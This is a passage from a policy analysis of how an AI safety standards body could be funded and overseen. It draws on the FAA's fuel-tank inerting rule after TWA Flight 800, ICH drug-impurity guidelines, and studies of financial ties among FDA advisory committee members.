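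Some critics object to companies setting the standards at all. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published, groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. A body like FINRA might satisfy them if its supervisor could rewrite the standards and had the staff to do so, but one like NERC probably would not.

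Nguyen and colleagues reply with a plan that separates three jobs. The first is to write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", which AI companies would not fund. The second is to build shared testing equipment and software, which companies would fund through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. The third is to evaluate the models, which institutions with a record of public-interest work would do, for instance the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

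This would keep company money away from the most sensitive decision. But unless the specification fixed the difficulty of any simulated network, the tools and the number of attempts, industry would regain influence through the equipment, making up for some of what it had lost over the text. The plan also leaves out who would pay for the evaluations. Government money is subject to politics, and a foundation's endowment may include shares in AI companies, so the plan would need to define "neutral" funding.

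Under the proposal, developers would also promise funding and model access together for several years at a time, including access to models they use only internally. A developer could not keep paying while quietly withholding its most worrying model.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the example of accounting. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. From 2001 the members of its successor worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join, but not over the standards the members wrote. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

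A compulsory levy is another way to limit the influence that developers gain by funding the body. Since 2002, American public companies have had to pay a fee that funds their national accounting standards board. Electricity customers ultimately pay for NERC through charges that FERC approves. A developer that had to pay a levy based on its revenue could not withhold money to punish the body for a failed test, although it could still lobby Congress to reduce the levy.

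Anthropic's June framework lists a common industry fund as one option and suggests assigning well-rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Its draft bill, as CNA describes it, lets a laboratory pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls that a conflict of interest. The same arrangement could reward the more lenient of two verifiers in California, and the June framework addresses the problem better than the reported bill does.

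Federal oversight also threatens the standards body's independence. Gadinis argues that, since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president who wanted a friendly company's model on the market could pressure the SEC, and through it the standards body. Letting regulators control only appointments, as in accounting, would reduce that risk. But a private standard cannot bind American developers unless a public authority adopts it, so some official would have to keep the power to reject it.

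### Small and open developers

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety to lobby for rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

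Hassabis's answer is to exempt every model below the frontier and give open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption would fully protect most small developers, but it would not help one that reached the frontier, where a rival would most want to slow it down. If preparing for a review cost $5 million, that would be 10 per cent of a $50 million budget and 0.1 per cent of a $5 billion one. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue, but the developer would still need engineers to prepare for the review.

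Hassabis wants developers to fix critical weaknesses found after release, which is harder with open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it quickly, but a developer that has published the weights can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. The standards body might therefore require better evaluation results from open models before release. That could amount to a ban on the most capable open models, and open-source developers would suspect their closed competitors of having wanted one. A few seats on the board would let open-source developers argue against the requirement but not block it.

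### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and the scientific director of the non-profit safety organisation LawZero, criticised the plan to start with a voluntary system, although he said he understood the pragmatic case for it. Kahn reports that Bengio wanted both "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits of compliance.

Hassabis says that the requirement could "quickly follow" once the assessment has proved effective and robust. He gives no date and does not say who would decide whether it had met that standard. Developers would have reason to look for another flaw in the tests whenever a decision approached, and because the science is young, they would usually find one. Meanwhile, a developer with something to hide could decline to take part.

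NERC is a discouraging precedent. It began as a voluntary body in 1968, and its first binding standards took effect in 2007, after a blackout across much of the north-east led Congress to act. A statute could avoid a similar delay by making the AI tests binding on a set date unless the supervising agency found them unfit. The companies would then no longer benefit from delay.

### Tests that may not be good enough

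Nguyen and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet certify a frontier model with much confidence. Models advance beyond what benchmarks can measure, testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate for one version may mean little after the developer changes it. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state openly that early evaluations are provisional.

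A process rule goes out of date more slowly than a required test score, and an outsider can check whether a developer followed it. But a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Auditing under the White House accord has the same weakness, because auditors check only that controls work as the company intended. It would be safer to set pass marks for the few dangers that testers can measure reasonably well and process rules for the rest.

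The body's security would also affect what it could publish. Its early access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for spies, and attackers could use some of its findings. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential reports to developers, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want the levels fixed before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. They would also reserve seats for allied governments, which might otherwise be reluctant to accept ratings from an American body funded by American companies.

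Hassabis's main answer to the immaturity of the tests is to revise them every quarter, but that schedule is hard to combine with federal approval. The SEC's normal 45-day review would take up half of each quarter, and a full 240-day review would last more than two and a half quarters. A compromise could follow FINRA's procedure for minor rules. The agency could approve the risk limit and the method for setting a pass mark in advance. The body could then replace individual tests immediately, and the agency could suspend a new test if it found that the change had made the standard easier to meet.

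## The aviation advisory committee and the fuel-tank rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes binding safety rules for aircraft and runs its own research laboratories. It also takes advice from a standing panel, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC), whose members include unions, passenger groups and the firms the FAA regulates. Unlike the power companies that vote on NERC's standards, ARAC's members have no vote on the FAA's rules, but they can influence a rule through their estimates. In 2001 an ARAC working group advised that systems to prevent fuel-tank explosions would cost about 40 times what they were worth. Seven years later the FAA issued a rule that led airlines to install them.

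### How the committee works

The FAA's *Charter of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee* allows up to 30 members, who represent organisations such as manufacturers, airlines, airports, repair firms, unions and passenger groups. They serve without pay for renewable two-year terms. Most members openly represent an interest, so the conflict-of-interest rules for independent experts do not apply to them.

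The committee works only on tasks that the FAA assigns. A working group of specialists studies the problem, estimates costs and, if the task calls for it, drafts rule text and guidance on how to comply. The group gives its recommendation to the committee, which votes on whether to send it to the FAA. The agency may accept the advice, change it or ignore it. If it wants a new rule, it must still publish a proposal and consider public comments.

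The committee's future was uncertain in 2026. The FAA had sought new members the previous September, according to PRIA's *FAA Recruits Volunteers for Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2025). But AviationPros' *How Aviation Professionals Can Maintain Public Engagement When Executive Agencies Disengage* (2026) reported in January that the agency had ended advisory-committee appointments, including that of ARSA, a trade association for repair stations. The committee's charter was due to expire on 14 September 2026 unless the government renewed it. The FAA also uses temporary committees for single subjects. Its *Part 91 Passenger Carrying ARC Charter* (2026) set one up in April to consider parachuting flights and other subjects.

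### Two working groups on fuel tanks

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. On many aircraft, air-conditioning equipment under this tank heats the fuel and makes the vapour easier to ignite.

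The FAA had always tried to prevent explosions by keeping sparks out of the tanks. The NTSB wanted the agency to deal with the fuel vapour as well. One way is inerting, or adding nitrogen to the space above the fuel until there is too little oxygen for a fire.

The FAA first gave the problem to an ARAC working group that had six months to report. In its task notice, FAA (1998), the agency said that much of the cost data companies had supplied was commercially sensitive, and told the group to invite those companies to take part. Inviting them was a practical way to get the data, but it meant that the firms facing the costs would help estimate them.

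ARAC's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* compared inerting with options such as insulation, ventilation and less flammable fuel, which would have cost up to $60 billion outside the United States. The group drafted rule text for future aircraft designs, but for existing aircraft it recommended only more study of ventilation and of inerting on the ground. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal that this fell far short of what the NTSB wanted. Paul Hudson of the Aviation Consumer Action Project was the only committee member to vote against the report, and he called its recommendations "inadequate".

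In July 2000 the FAA set up a second group and gave it a year to study inerting. Its co-chairs came from Boeing and British Airways. The other members represented airlines, manufacturers, oil companies, gas suppliers, pilots, machinists, American and European regulators, and the families of air-crash victims. About 70 experts spent more than 50,000 hours on the work. ARAC's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) gives these estimates for the world's airliners from 2005 to 2020:

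| System | How it works | Cost | Benefit | Explosions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based | Airport equipment pumps nitrogen into heated centre tanks at the gate | $10.37 billion | $0.245 billion | 0.87 |
| Onboard, ground only | The aircraft makes nitrogen for those tanks between flights | $11.60 billion | $0.219 billion | 0.77 |
| Onboard, full | The aircraft makes nitrogen for every tank, throughout the flight | $20.78 billion | $0.441 billion | 1.03 |
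| Hybrid | A smaller version of the full system, for heated centre tanks only | $9.90 billion | $0.257 billion | 0.91 |

Even the hybrid system would have cost 38.5 times its estimated benefit. The FAA had asked for rule text based on a system that could pass its cost-benefit test. The group found no such system, so it drafted no text and recommended more research, including work on better membranes for separating nitrogen from air.

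Two of the group's assumptions kept the benefit low. It assumed that a separate FAA rule on sparks and other ignition sources would prevent 75 per cent of future explosions, which left few for inerting to prevent. A majority of members found this reasonable, but the group did not reach consensus. It also counted benefits only until 2020, about six years after the last aircraft would have received its equipment. On the other hand, the group did not subtract the deaths that inerting itself could cause. It forecast that nitrogen could suffocate between 24 and 81 people over the period, though it admitted that it lacked the expertise to assess this risk with confidence.

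According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's acting chairman, Carol Carmody, said she was "disappointed" by the cost-benefit analysis and that the work showed inerting had significant safety benefits. The families' group formally dissented in March 2002, according to NADA/F's *Fuel Tank Inerting*.

### The FAA's simpler system

The FAA researched inerting itself while the working group met, and continued afterwards. Its design focused on the heated centre tank. Air from the engines, already pressurised, passes through modules that remove much of the oxygen, and the nitrogen-rich air goes into the tank. The working group's full system had used cabin air that had already circulated, and needed more electrical power and compressed air than most aircraft could supply. But the idea of a simpler design was not new, because the group's hybrid was already a scaled-down onboard system for heated centre tanks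 alone.

FAA prototypes flew successfully on an Airbus A320, a Boeing 747 and a Boeing 737. Boeing applied in 2002 for approval of a system for the 747. The FAA later approved systems for the 747 and the 737, which performed as expected when tried in airline service on two aircraft of each type.

The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) proposed a general rule limiting how often a tank could contain flammable vapour. The FAA estimated that the vapour in a heated centre tank could explode during 12 to 24 per cent of operating time. The proposal would have cut that to an average of 3 per cent, leaving manufacturers to choose inerting or another method. The limit is a requirement in the sense used here because an outsider can repeat the calculation for a given aircraft.

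Mark Rosenker, then the NTSB's chairman, complained that flammability was "largely unchanged" ten years after the accident and that the proposal left out most wing tanks and the country's cargo fleet (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The final rule extended the requirement to newly built cargo aircraft but did not require operators to modify existing ones.

The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) estimated that the rule would cost $1.012 billion and bring $657 million in benefits for aircraft in the United States up to 2042. The rule still failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, and the FAA gave only a 26 per cent chance that the benefits would exceed the costs. The FAA adopted it anyway because it now had a practical way to prevent a rare catastrophe.

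An accountable agency made this decision about the risk limit openly, with the unfavourable figures in view. Other officials could reasonably have decided differently. The European aviation regulator, EASA, planned to require protection in new designs but had not yet decided whether to require it on existing aircraft.

### Why the estimates changed

The totals from 2001 and 2008 are not directly comparable because they cover different fleets and periods, but dividing cost by the number of explosions prevented gives a rough comparison. The hybrid system of 2001 would have cost about $10.9 billion per explosion prevented. The 2008 rule would prevent about 1.5 explosions, at roughly $670 million each.

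Industry interest could explain part of the difference. Manufacturers and airlines led the 2001 group, and a majority of its members accepted the assumption that the ignition rule would prevent 75 per cent of explosions. The FAA later used 50 per cent. Using that figure in 2001 would have doubled the estimated number of explosions prevented by inerting and cut the cost of preventing each one to about $5.4 billion. This is still eight times the 2008 figure, so changing the disputed assumption could not have reversed the conclusion.

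The evidence that members deliberately skewed their estimates is weak. The group published its assumptions and said the benefits would be greater if the ignition rule worked less well than expected. Boeing, which had supplied one of the co-chairs, applied to certify an inerting system the following year.

The FAA's instructions are a less convincing explanation. The FAA asked the group to assess the most expensive option, a system that kept every tank inert throughout normal flight, but it also allowed the group to consider other methods and told it to look for ways to reduce costs, such as leaving out backup equipment. The group used this freedom to study the hybrid, which cost less than half as much as the full system but was still far too expensive by its estimates.

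The record best supports real engineering progress as the explanation. In 2001 the group wrote that most aircraft in service had too little space for a full onboard system, and it listed weight and space as problems for the hybrid. By 2008 a retrofit kit for a 737 or an A320 weighed 84 pounds, and the FAA expected airlines to retrofit 2,732 aircraft. The later analysis also covered a longer period, which helped because it counted the benefits over each aircraft's remaining life. The published totals do not show exactly how much each change contributed, but the prototypes flew, and that is evidence of engineering progress that does not depend on the choice of assumptions.

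The group may still have judged the technology of its day correctly. Its conclusion applied to "present technology maturity levels", and the research it recommended was sensible. The danger was that the FAA might have treated a finding about 2001 designs as a permanent judgment on inerting.

### What the regulator could check

A panel can weaken a safety requirement by changing the assumptions used to estimate its benefits, even if nobody votes against safety. In 2008, the FAA forecast that passenger aircraft with heated centre tanks would fly 364 million hours. At one explosion per 100 million hours, there would be 3.64 explosions if nobody took further action. If the ignition rule prevented half of them, 1.82 would remain, and inerting would prevent 1.52 of those. It would miss the rest because airlines needed years to install it. The main trade association for American airlines wanted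 the FAA to assume that the ignition rule would prevent 90 per cent of explosions. Inerting would then prevent only about 0.3 explosions, which would reduce the estimated benefit of requiring it by four-fifths.

The FAA had evidence against the working group's higher figure of 75 per cent. After manufacturers had finished the safety reviews required by the ignition rule, new ignition sources kept appearing, including a loose screw that could fall into the windings of an A320 fuel pump. In an earlier case, a manufacturer had claimed that the chance of an ignition source developing was about one in a billion flight hours, but a later review of the same models found about 80 new unsafe conditions. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, judged that 50 per cent was reasonable and 75 per cent too optimistic.

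Companies disputed many of the FAA's other figures in their comments on the 2005 proposal, and sometimes they were right:

| Estimate | FAA in 2005 | Industry comments | FAA in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion rate before the new ignition measures | One per 60 million flight hours | One per 140 million (most commenters) or 100 million (Boeing) | One per 100 million |
| Explosions that the ignition rule prevents | 50% | 75–90% | 50% |
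| Cost to retrofit one aircraft | $135,000–214,000 | $600,000–1 million, for an Airbus | $110,000–250,000 |
| Cost to replace the air-separation modules | $5,275–28,814 | $30,520–151,000 (Boeing) | Boeing's figures |
| Price of a gallon of fuel | $1.00 | $1.50–2.11 | $2.01 |
| Value of preventing one death | $3 million | $3 million | $5.5 million |

The FAA had badly underestimated the cost of replacement modules, and Boeing's data corrected the mistake. The FAA judged the industry's retrofit estimate to be several times too high. It based its own estimate on a patented kit from a group of suppliers that had working prototypes. Those suppliers had a reason to quote a low price because they wanted to sell the kit, but the airlines had the opposite interest, so the FAA learned more from the two sets of figures than it would have from either alone. The value of preventing a death is different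 because it cannot be measured in a laboratory. The FAA chose a central figure and also published results for $3 million and $8 million.

The FAA's most useful technical contribution was building and flying an inerting system. If its engineers had only reviewed the 2001 report, they could have replaced its 75 per cent figure with 50 and still found inerting far too expensive. The prototypes let the agency challenge the claim that the equipment was impractical, which it could not have done by checking the report's arithmetic.

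The same distinction applies to AI. A panel of developers might advise against a new safeguard because existing account checks already stop 90 per cent of attackers, or because the safeguard would make a model too slow to sell. A government body that tests models, such as AISI, could test the first claim by trying to get past the account checks. To test the second, it would need to build the safeguard and run it on a comparable model, which requires engineers, computing power and probably the developer's help.

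Even a capable regulator can be slow. The rule gave airlines until 2017 to finish the retrofits, 21 years after the TWA explosion.

### The draft for new aircraft

ARAC's advice had a better result for future aircraft designs. The 1998 working group had supplied rule text for them, and the FAA took up the idea in *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (1999). The new design standard came into force in 2001, together with the ignition rule.

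The existing design standard, which a committee with many industry members had helped to produce, changed at least one important aircraft, the Boeing 787. When the FAA calculated the cost of the 2008 rule, it left out the 787 because that model already needed a system to reduce flammability to meet the standard.

The industry's advice was most useful for new aircraft, where following it cost the least. Designers can reserve space and power for the equipment from the start, and airlines do not have to take aircraft out of service to install it.

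So far, the standard has succeeded in getting the equipment onto the 787, but the aircraft's accident record cannot yet show how many lives the standard has saved. At the FAA's historical rate of one explosion per 100 million flight hours, 1,000 aircraft that each flew 4,000 hours a year would have about one explosion every 25 years even without protection.

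## Drug regulation, joint limits and committee votes

Two examples from drug regulation provide evidence that is unavailable from the aviation committee. In the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), regulators and industry associations write technical guidelines together, some of which set exact numerical limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on individual drugs. It publishes transcripts of their meetings, so researchers have compared members' votes with their financial ties to drug companies.

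### How regulators and firms write a guideline

The ICH began in 1990 as a conference of regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States. They wanted to spare companies from repeating similar tests for each market. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* that the conference became a formal council in October 2015. Regulators from other countries have since joined.

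Each guideline goes through the same steps:

| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Experts describe the problem in a concept paper | A management committee of regulators and industry associations |
| 1 | A working group writes a technical document | Everyone in the group, including industry |
| 2 | The document becomes a draft guideline, open to public comment | The whole assembly endorses the document, but only regulators endorse the draft guideline |
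| 3 | The group discusses the comments and revises the draft | Industry joins the discussion, but only the regulators' experts sign |
| 4 | The draft becomes an ICH guideline | Regulators only |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Each regulator, under its own procedures |

An industry delegate may lead the drafting up to Step 2, and a regulator then takes over for the revision, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a guide for patients who take part in drug development. Finally, the regulators' experts sign the revised text and the regulatory members adopt it, according to LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*.

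Industry therefore has the most power before the public sees anything. At Step 1 an industry association can hold out against a number it dislikes, because everyone must agree, but at Step 4 it cannot block a text that the regulators want. Unlike in the example of the five AI firms, where unanimity produced a threshold that no model reached, the regulators here can also refuse to agree. They can write their own rules if the talks fail, and no company can sell a new drug without their approval. A company that wants a single set of tests for all its markets has a reason to compromise.

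### A limit on impurities

Guideline Q3A shows how specific the result can be. It deals with impurities in the active ingredient of a new drug, such as chemicals left over from manufacturing. FDA's *Q3A Impurities in New Drug Substances* sets three thresholds that depend on the largest dose a patient takes in a day. For doses up to 2 grams, they are:

- **Reporting:** the company must report any impurity above 0.05 per cent of the ingredient.
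- **Identification:** it must work out the chemical structure of any impurity above 0.10 per cent or 1.0 milligram a day, whichever is lower.
- **Qualification:** it must show that an impurity is safe if there is more than 0.15 per cent or 1.0 milligram a day, whichever is lower.

Suppose the maximum dose is 800 milligrams a day. The reporting threshold is then 0.4 milligrams and the identification threshold 0.8. For qualification, 0.15 per cent of the dose would be 1.2 milligrams, so the cap of 1.0 milligram applies instead, which is 0.125 per cent. A company that finds four impurities would have these duties:

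| Impurity | Share of the ingredient | Daily intake | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04% | 0.32 mg | Nothing |
| B | 0.08% | 0.64 mg | Report it |
| C | 0.12% | 0.96 mg | Report and identify it |
| D | 0.14% | 1.12 mg | Report it, identify it and show that it is safe |

The company can purify the ingredient until the daily intake of impurity D is no more than 1.0 milligram, show that earlier animal or clinical studies already exposed their subjects to as much of the impurity, or run new safety studies. The qualification threshold works like a capability threshold for AI because crossing it triggers further work but does not automatically ban the product.

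This is a requirement in the full sense used here, because a laboratory with the right instruments can measure the four impurities and reach the same conclusions without asking the company what it meant by "significant". The guideline leaves some room for judgement, since an unusually toxic impurity may need a lower threshold. It also doesn't cover every product. An earlier text published by Japan's regulator, the PMDA, excludes biological products, peptides and herbal products, among others.

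The guideline is precise but has limited legal force. The FDA's version is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", so a company may propose another method. But the EMA says that the ICH's regulatory members are expected to implement the guidelines they adopt. A company that departs from the guideline also has to persuade the official who decides on its drug to accept its method. China's recommended standard for chatbots puts similar pressure on companies through the filing process.

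The revised text went out for consultation in November 1999, was approved in Europe in February 2002 and took effect that August, according to EMA's *Impurities Testing Guideline* (2006). It took this long even though it updated an existing guideline on a subject that chemists already understood well. The slow pace did little harm because the thresholds do not go out of date quickly. The only later change the EMA lists, in October 2006, was to an attachment that illustrates how to report results.

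Q3A does not state how much harm its thresholds allow, but another ICH guideline, M7, comes close. It covers impurities that can damage DNA, and its usual limit for lifelong treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day, less than a six-hundredth of Q3A's 1.0 milligram. M7's limit corresponds to a theoretical extra lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 100,000. Regulators and firms can therefore agree on a number derived from an explicit risk limit, and the regulators remain responsible for adopting it.

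### Did harmonisation weaken animal testing?

The ICH's toxicology guidelines of the 1990s were more controversial. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed (2002) argued that regulators and large drug companies used the promise of innovation to justify lower standards of toxicity testing. They thought it implausible that patients would gain enough from new drugs to make up for the weaker tests.

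ICH guidelines shortened some of the animal studies that regulators expected. For drugs that patients would take for a long time, American regulators had generally expected a 12-month study in a non-rodent, usually a dog, while European regulators accepted six months. A 1998 ICH guideline set the length at nine months, but Europe continued to accept six, so the guideline shortened the American test without lengthening the European one. The longest general toxicity study in rats fell from 12 months to six. A 1997 guideline let companies replace one of two long-term rodent cancer studies with a shorter test.

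Regulators replied on scientific grounds that the longer tests had added little. They examined past cases in which a 12-month study had found toxic effects that did not appear by six months, and concluded that nine months would usually be long enough. They also argued that the second long-term cancer study, normally in mice, had seldom affected a decision about a drug. A common standard also reduced animal testing, because companies no longer had to run both a six-month and a 12-month study to satisfy different regulators.

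This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tests became less able to detect harm. It doesn't answer the other part of the criticism, that faster testing would not bring patients much better drugs. It also relies on old studies. Once companies stopped routinely running 12-month studies, there was less new evidence on what might show up in the last three months. The FDA reduced this problem by keeping the option to ask for a longer study in particular cases.

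The criticism is better evidence that the changes favored industry than that they harmed patients. All three changes saved companies money, and industry delegates sat in the groups that wrote them. But regulators gave scientific reasons that other toxicologists could check, and a test that finds nothing new wastes animals and time. To show capture, a critic would need further evidence, such as a drug whose toxicity the longer test would have revealed, or a record of regulators' scientists objecting and being overruled.

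### Do members with financial ties vote differently?

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. The two that deal with opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers, according to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Each may also have an industry representative, who cannot vote. The committees often vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug, but the agency makes the decision.

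Most voting members are academics or doctors, and many have worked for drug companies as consultants, speakers or researchers. The FDA may exclude a member with a conflict of interest or grant a waiver. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined how common such ties were and whether they were associated with particular votes. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, so he had a position in the debate. The study reports its null results as fully as its other results.

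The researchers read the records of 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, and the FDA excluded only 1 per cent of committee members. To analyse votes, the researchers chose one yes-or-no question about a drug from each of 76 meetings. They then compared the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting, so they left out unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a relevant tie.

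| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Chance of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39–1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12–1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.17 |

A figure of 1.20 means that if half of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 60 per cent of those tied to a competitor would too. A simple theory of self-interest predicts the opposite, since approval of a rival's drug should hurt the company they are tied to. A simulation gave a similar result. Members tied to competitors cast 36 favourable votes, compared with about 29.5 if they had voted like their colleagues.

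Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry. They also note that 11 meetings were far too few to measure the effect of ties to the drug's own maker. The confidence interval for those meetings is wide enough to include considerable bias in either direction.

#### A larger sample

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The sample was large enough to separate members with ties only to the company under review from those who also had ties to its competitors.

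Pham-Kanter reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a member with a 60 per cent chance of voting yes has odds of 1.5. The last column below applies her ratios to that hypothetical 60 per cent chance.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote if members without ties have a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company under review | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
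| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| A seat on an advisory board, only for that company | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect. The middle result could therefore easily be due to luck, but the other two probably are not. According to the Milbank Quarterly's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, members who owned part of the company or gave paid talks only for that company also tended to vote more favourably. Members who had received appearance fees from both the company and its competitors were less likely to vote for the drug than members with no ties.

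Two explanations would fit the numbers. Someone with several clients may have less to gain from pleasing any one of them, or many companies may hire the most respected experts, who risk little by being critical.

None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. A company naturally invites doctors who already think well of its drug to join its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for it anyway. The cause matters less to an official choosing a panel than to a researcher, because someone very likely to favour the company is a poor choice for an impartial seat whether or not its money shaped their opinion.

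The studies also disagree about ties to competitors. Lurie and colleagues found that members with such ties favoured the drug under review, while Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among them. Her finding deserves more weight because her sample was larger. A 2009 study by the consultancy ERG for the FDA found no statistically significant link between members' ties of any kind and their votes.

Later studies have not reached a consensus. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link using a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their finances did. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and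 called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The most defensible reading is that having ties to only one company, especially close ties, is a warning sign, but that a rule treating all ties alike would exclude many people who vote much like everyone else.

### Would excluding them change the result?

Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes after excluding members with any conflict of interest. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. The majority's recommendation did not change at any meeting.

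The figure of 31 makes the effect look larger than it was. Suppose a committee supports a drug by 12 votes to 0 and three of its members have ties. Without them the vote is 9 to 0, so the margin falls by three even though they voted like everyone else. Up to half of the votes in the recount were unanimous in favour of the drug.

The size of the effect Pham-Kanter found also suggests that excluding members with ties to the company under review would rarely change the outcome of a vote. If a committee has two members tied only to that company, and each is 9 percentage points more likely to vote yes, together they add about 0.18 of a yes vote on average. If both sit on the company's advisory board, they add about 0.56.

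Rare cases can still be important. In 2005, outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, a committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, while members without conflicts cast 56 per cent of theirs in favour. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

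Excluding experts can also weaken a committee. Congress limited the FDA's power to grant conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007 and removed the limit in 2012. Cooper and Golec found that the tighter rule reduced the committees' expertise, and that votes for approval became more common. If they are right, a rule meant to make the committees more independent of drug companies also made them easier to persuade. This is only one study, and other things changed at the FDA in the same years, but it is a good reason to look for a qualified replacement before excluding an expert.

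An agency can often find experts without conflicts of interest. Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 committees had conflict rates of 20 per cent or less, while the committee on anaesthetics reached 51 per cent. Some fields have fewer independent experts than others, but part of the difference probably reflects how hard the agency looked for them.

### Influence without an expert's seat

The evidence is much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it. In Lurie's sample, drug companies had flown speakers to the meetings in 47 cases, and at least 32 patient groups that testified had received money from a company with an interest in the outcome.

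The speakers may still have been sincere. A company looks for patients whom its drug has helped, and they have good reason to be grateful. But the committee may hear little from patients whom the drug harmed or didn't help, because nobody pays for their travel.

Patient and consumer representatives on the committees pose a similar problem. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company that year. At 11 per cent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently. Kanter also wrote the 2014 study, under the name Pham-Kanter.

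The figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company donors if they could not find a list of its donors. The FDA's disclosure form makes such ties easy to miss. They belong in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not mention advocacy groups.

A seat for the public therefore does not guarantee independent representation. Someone has to pay for representing patients, and drug companies are often the ones willing to. A government could fund the representatives, or at least require their organisations to name donors before each meeting.

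### The committees in 2026

The FDA has usually followed its committees' advice. When the two disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA favoured approval more often than its advisers did, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). The FDA also consulted its committees less often as the period went on.

The decline became sharper in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven meetings that year, down from an average of 12 a year between 2021 and 2024. The FDA went against the committee in three of the seven cases, approving two drugs after negative votes and rejecting one after a positive vote. From 2020 to 2024 it had disagreed with committees 16 per cent of the time. Seven cases are too few to establish a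 change in that rate, because three or more disagreements would occur about 9 per cent of the time even at the old rate.

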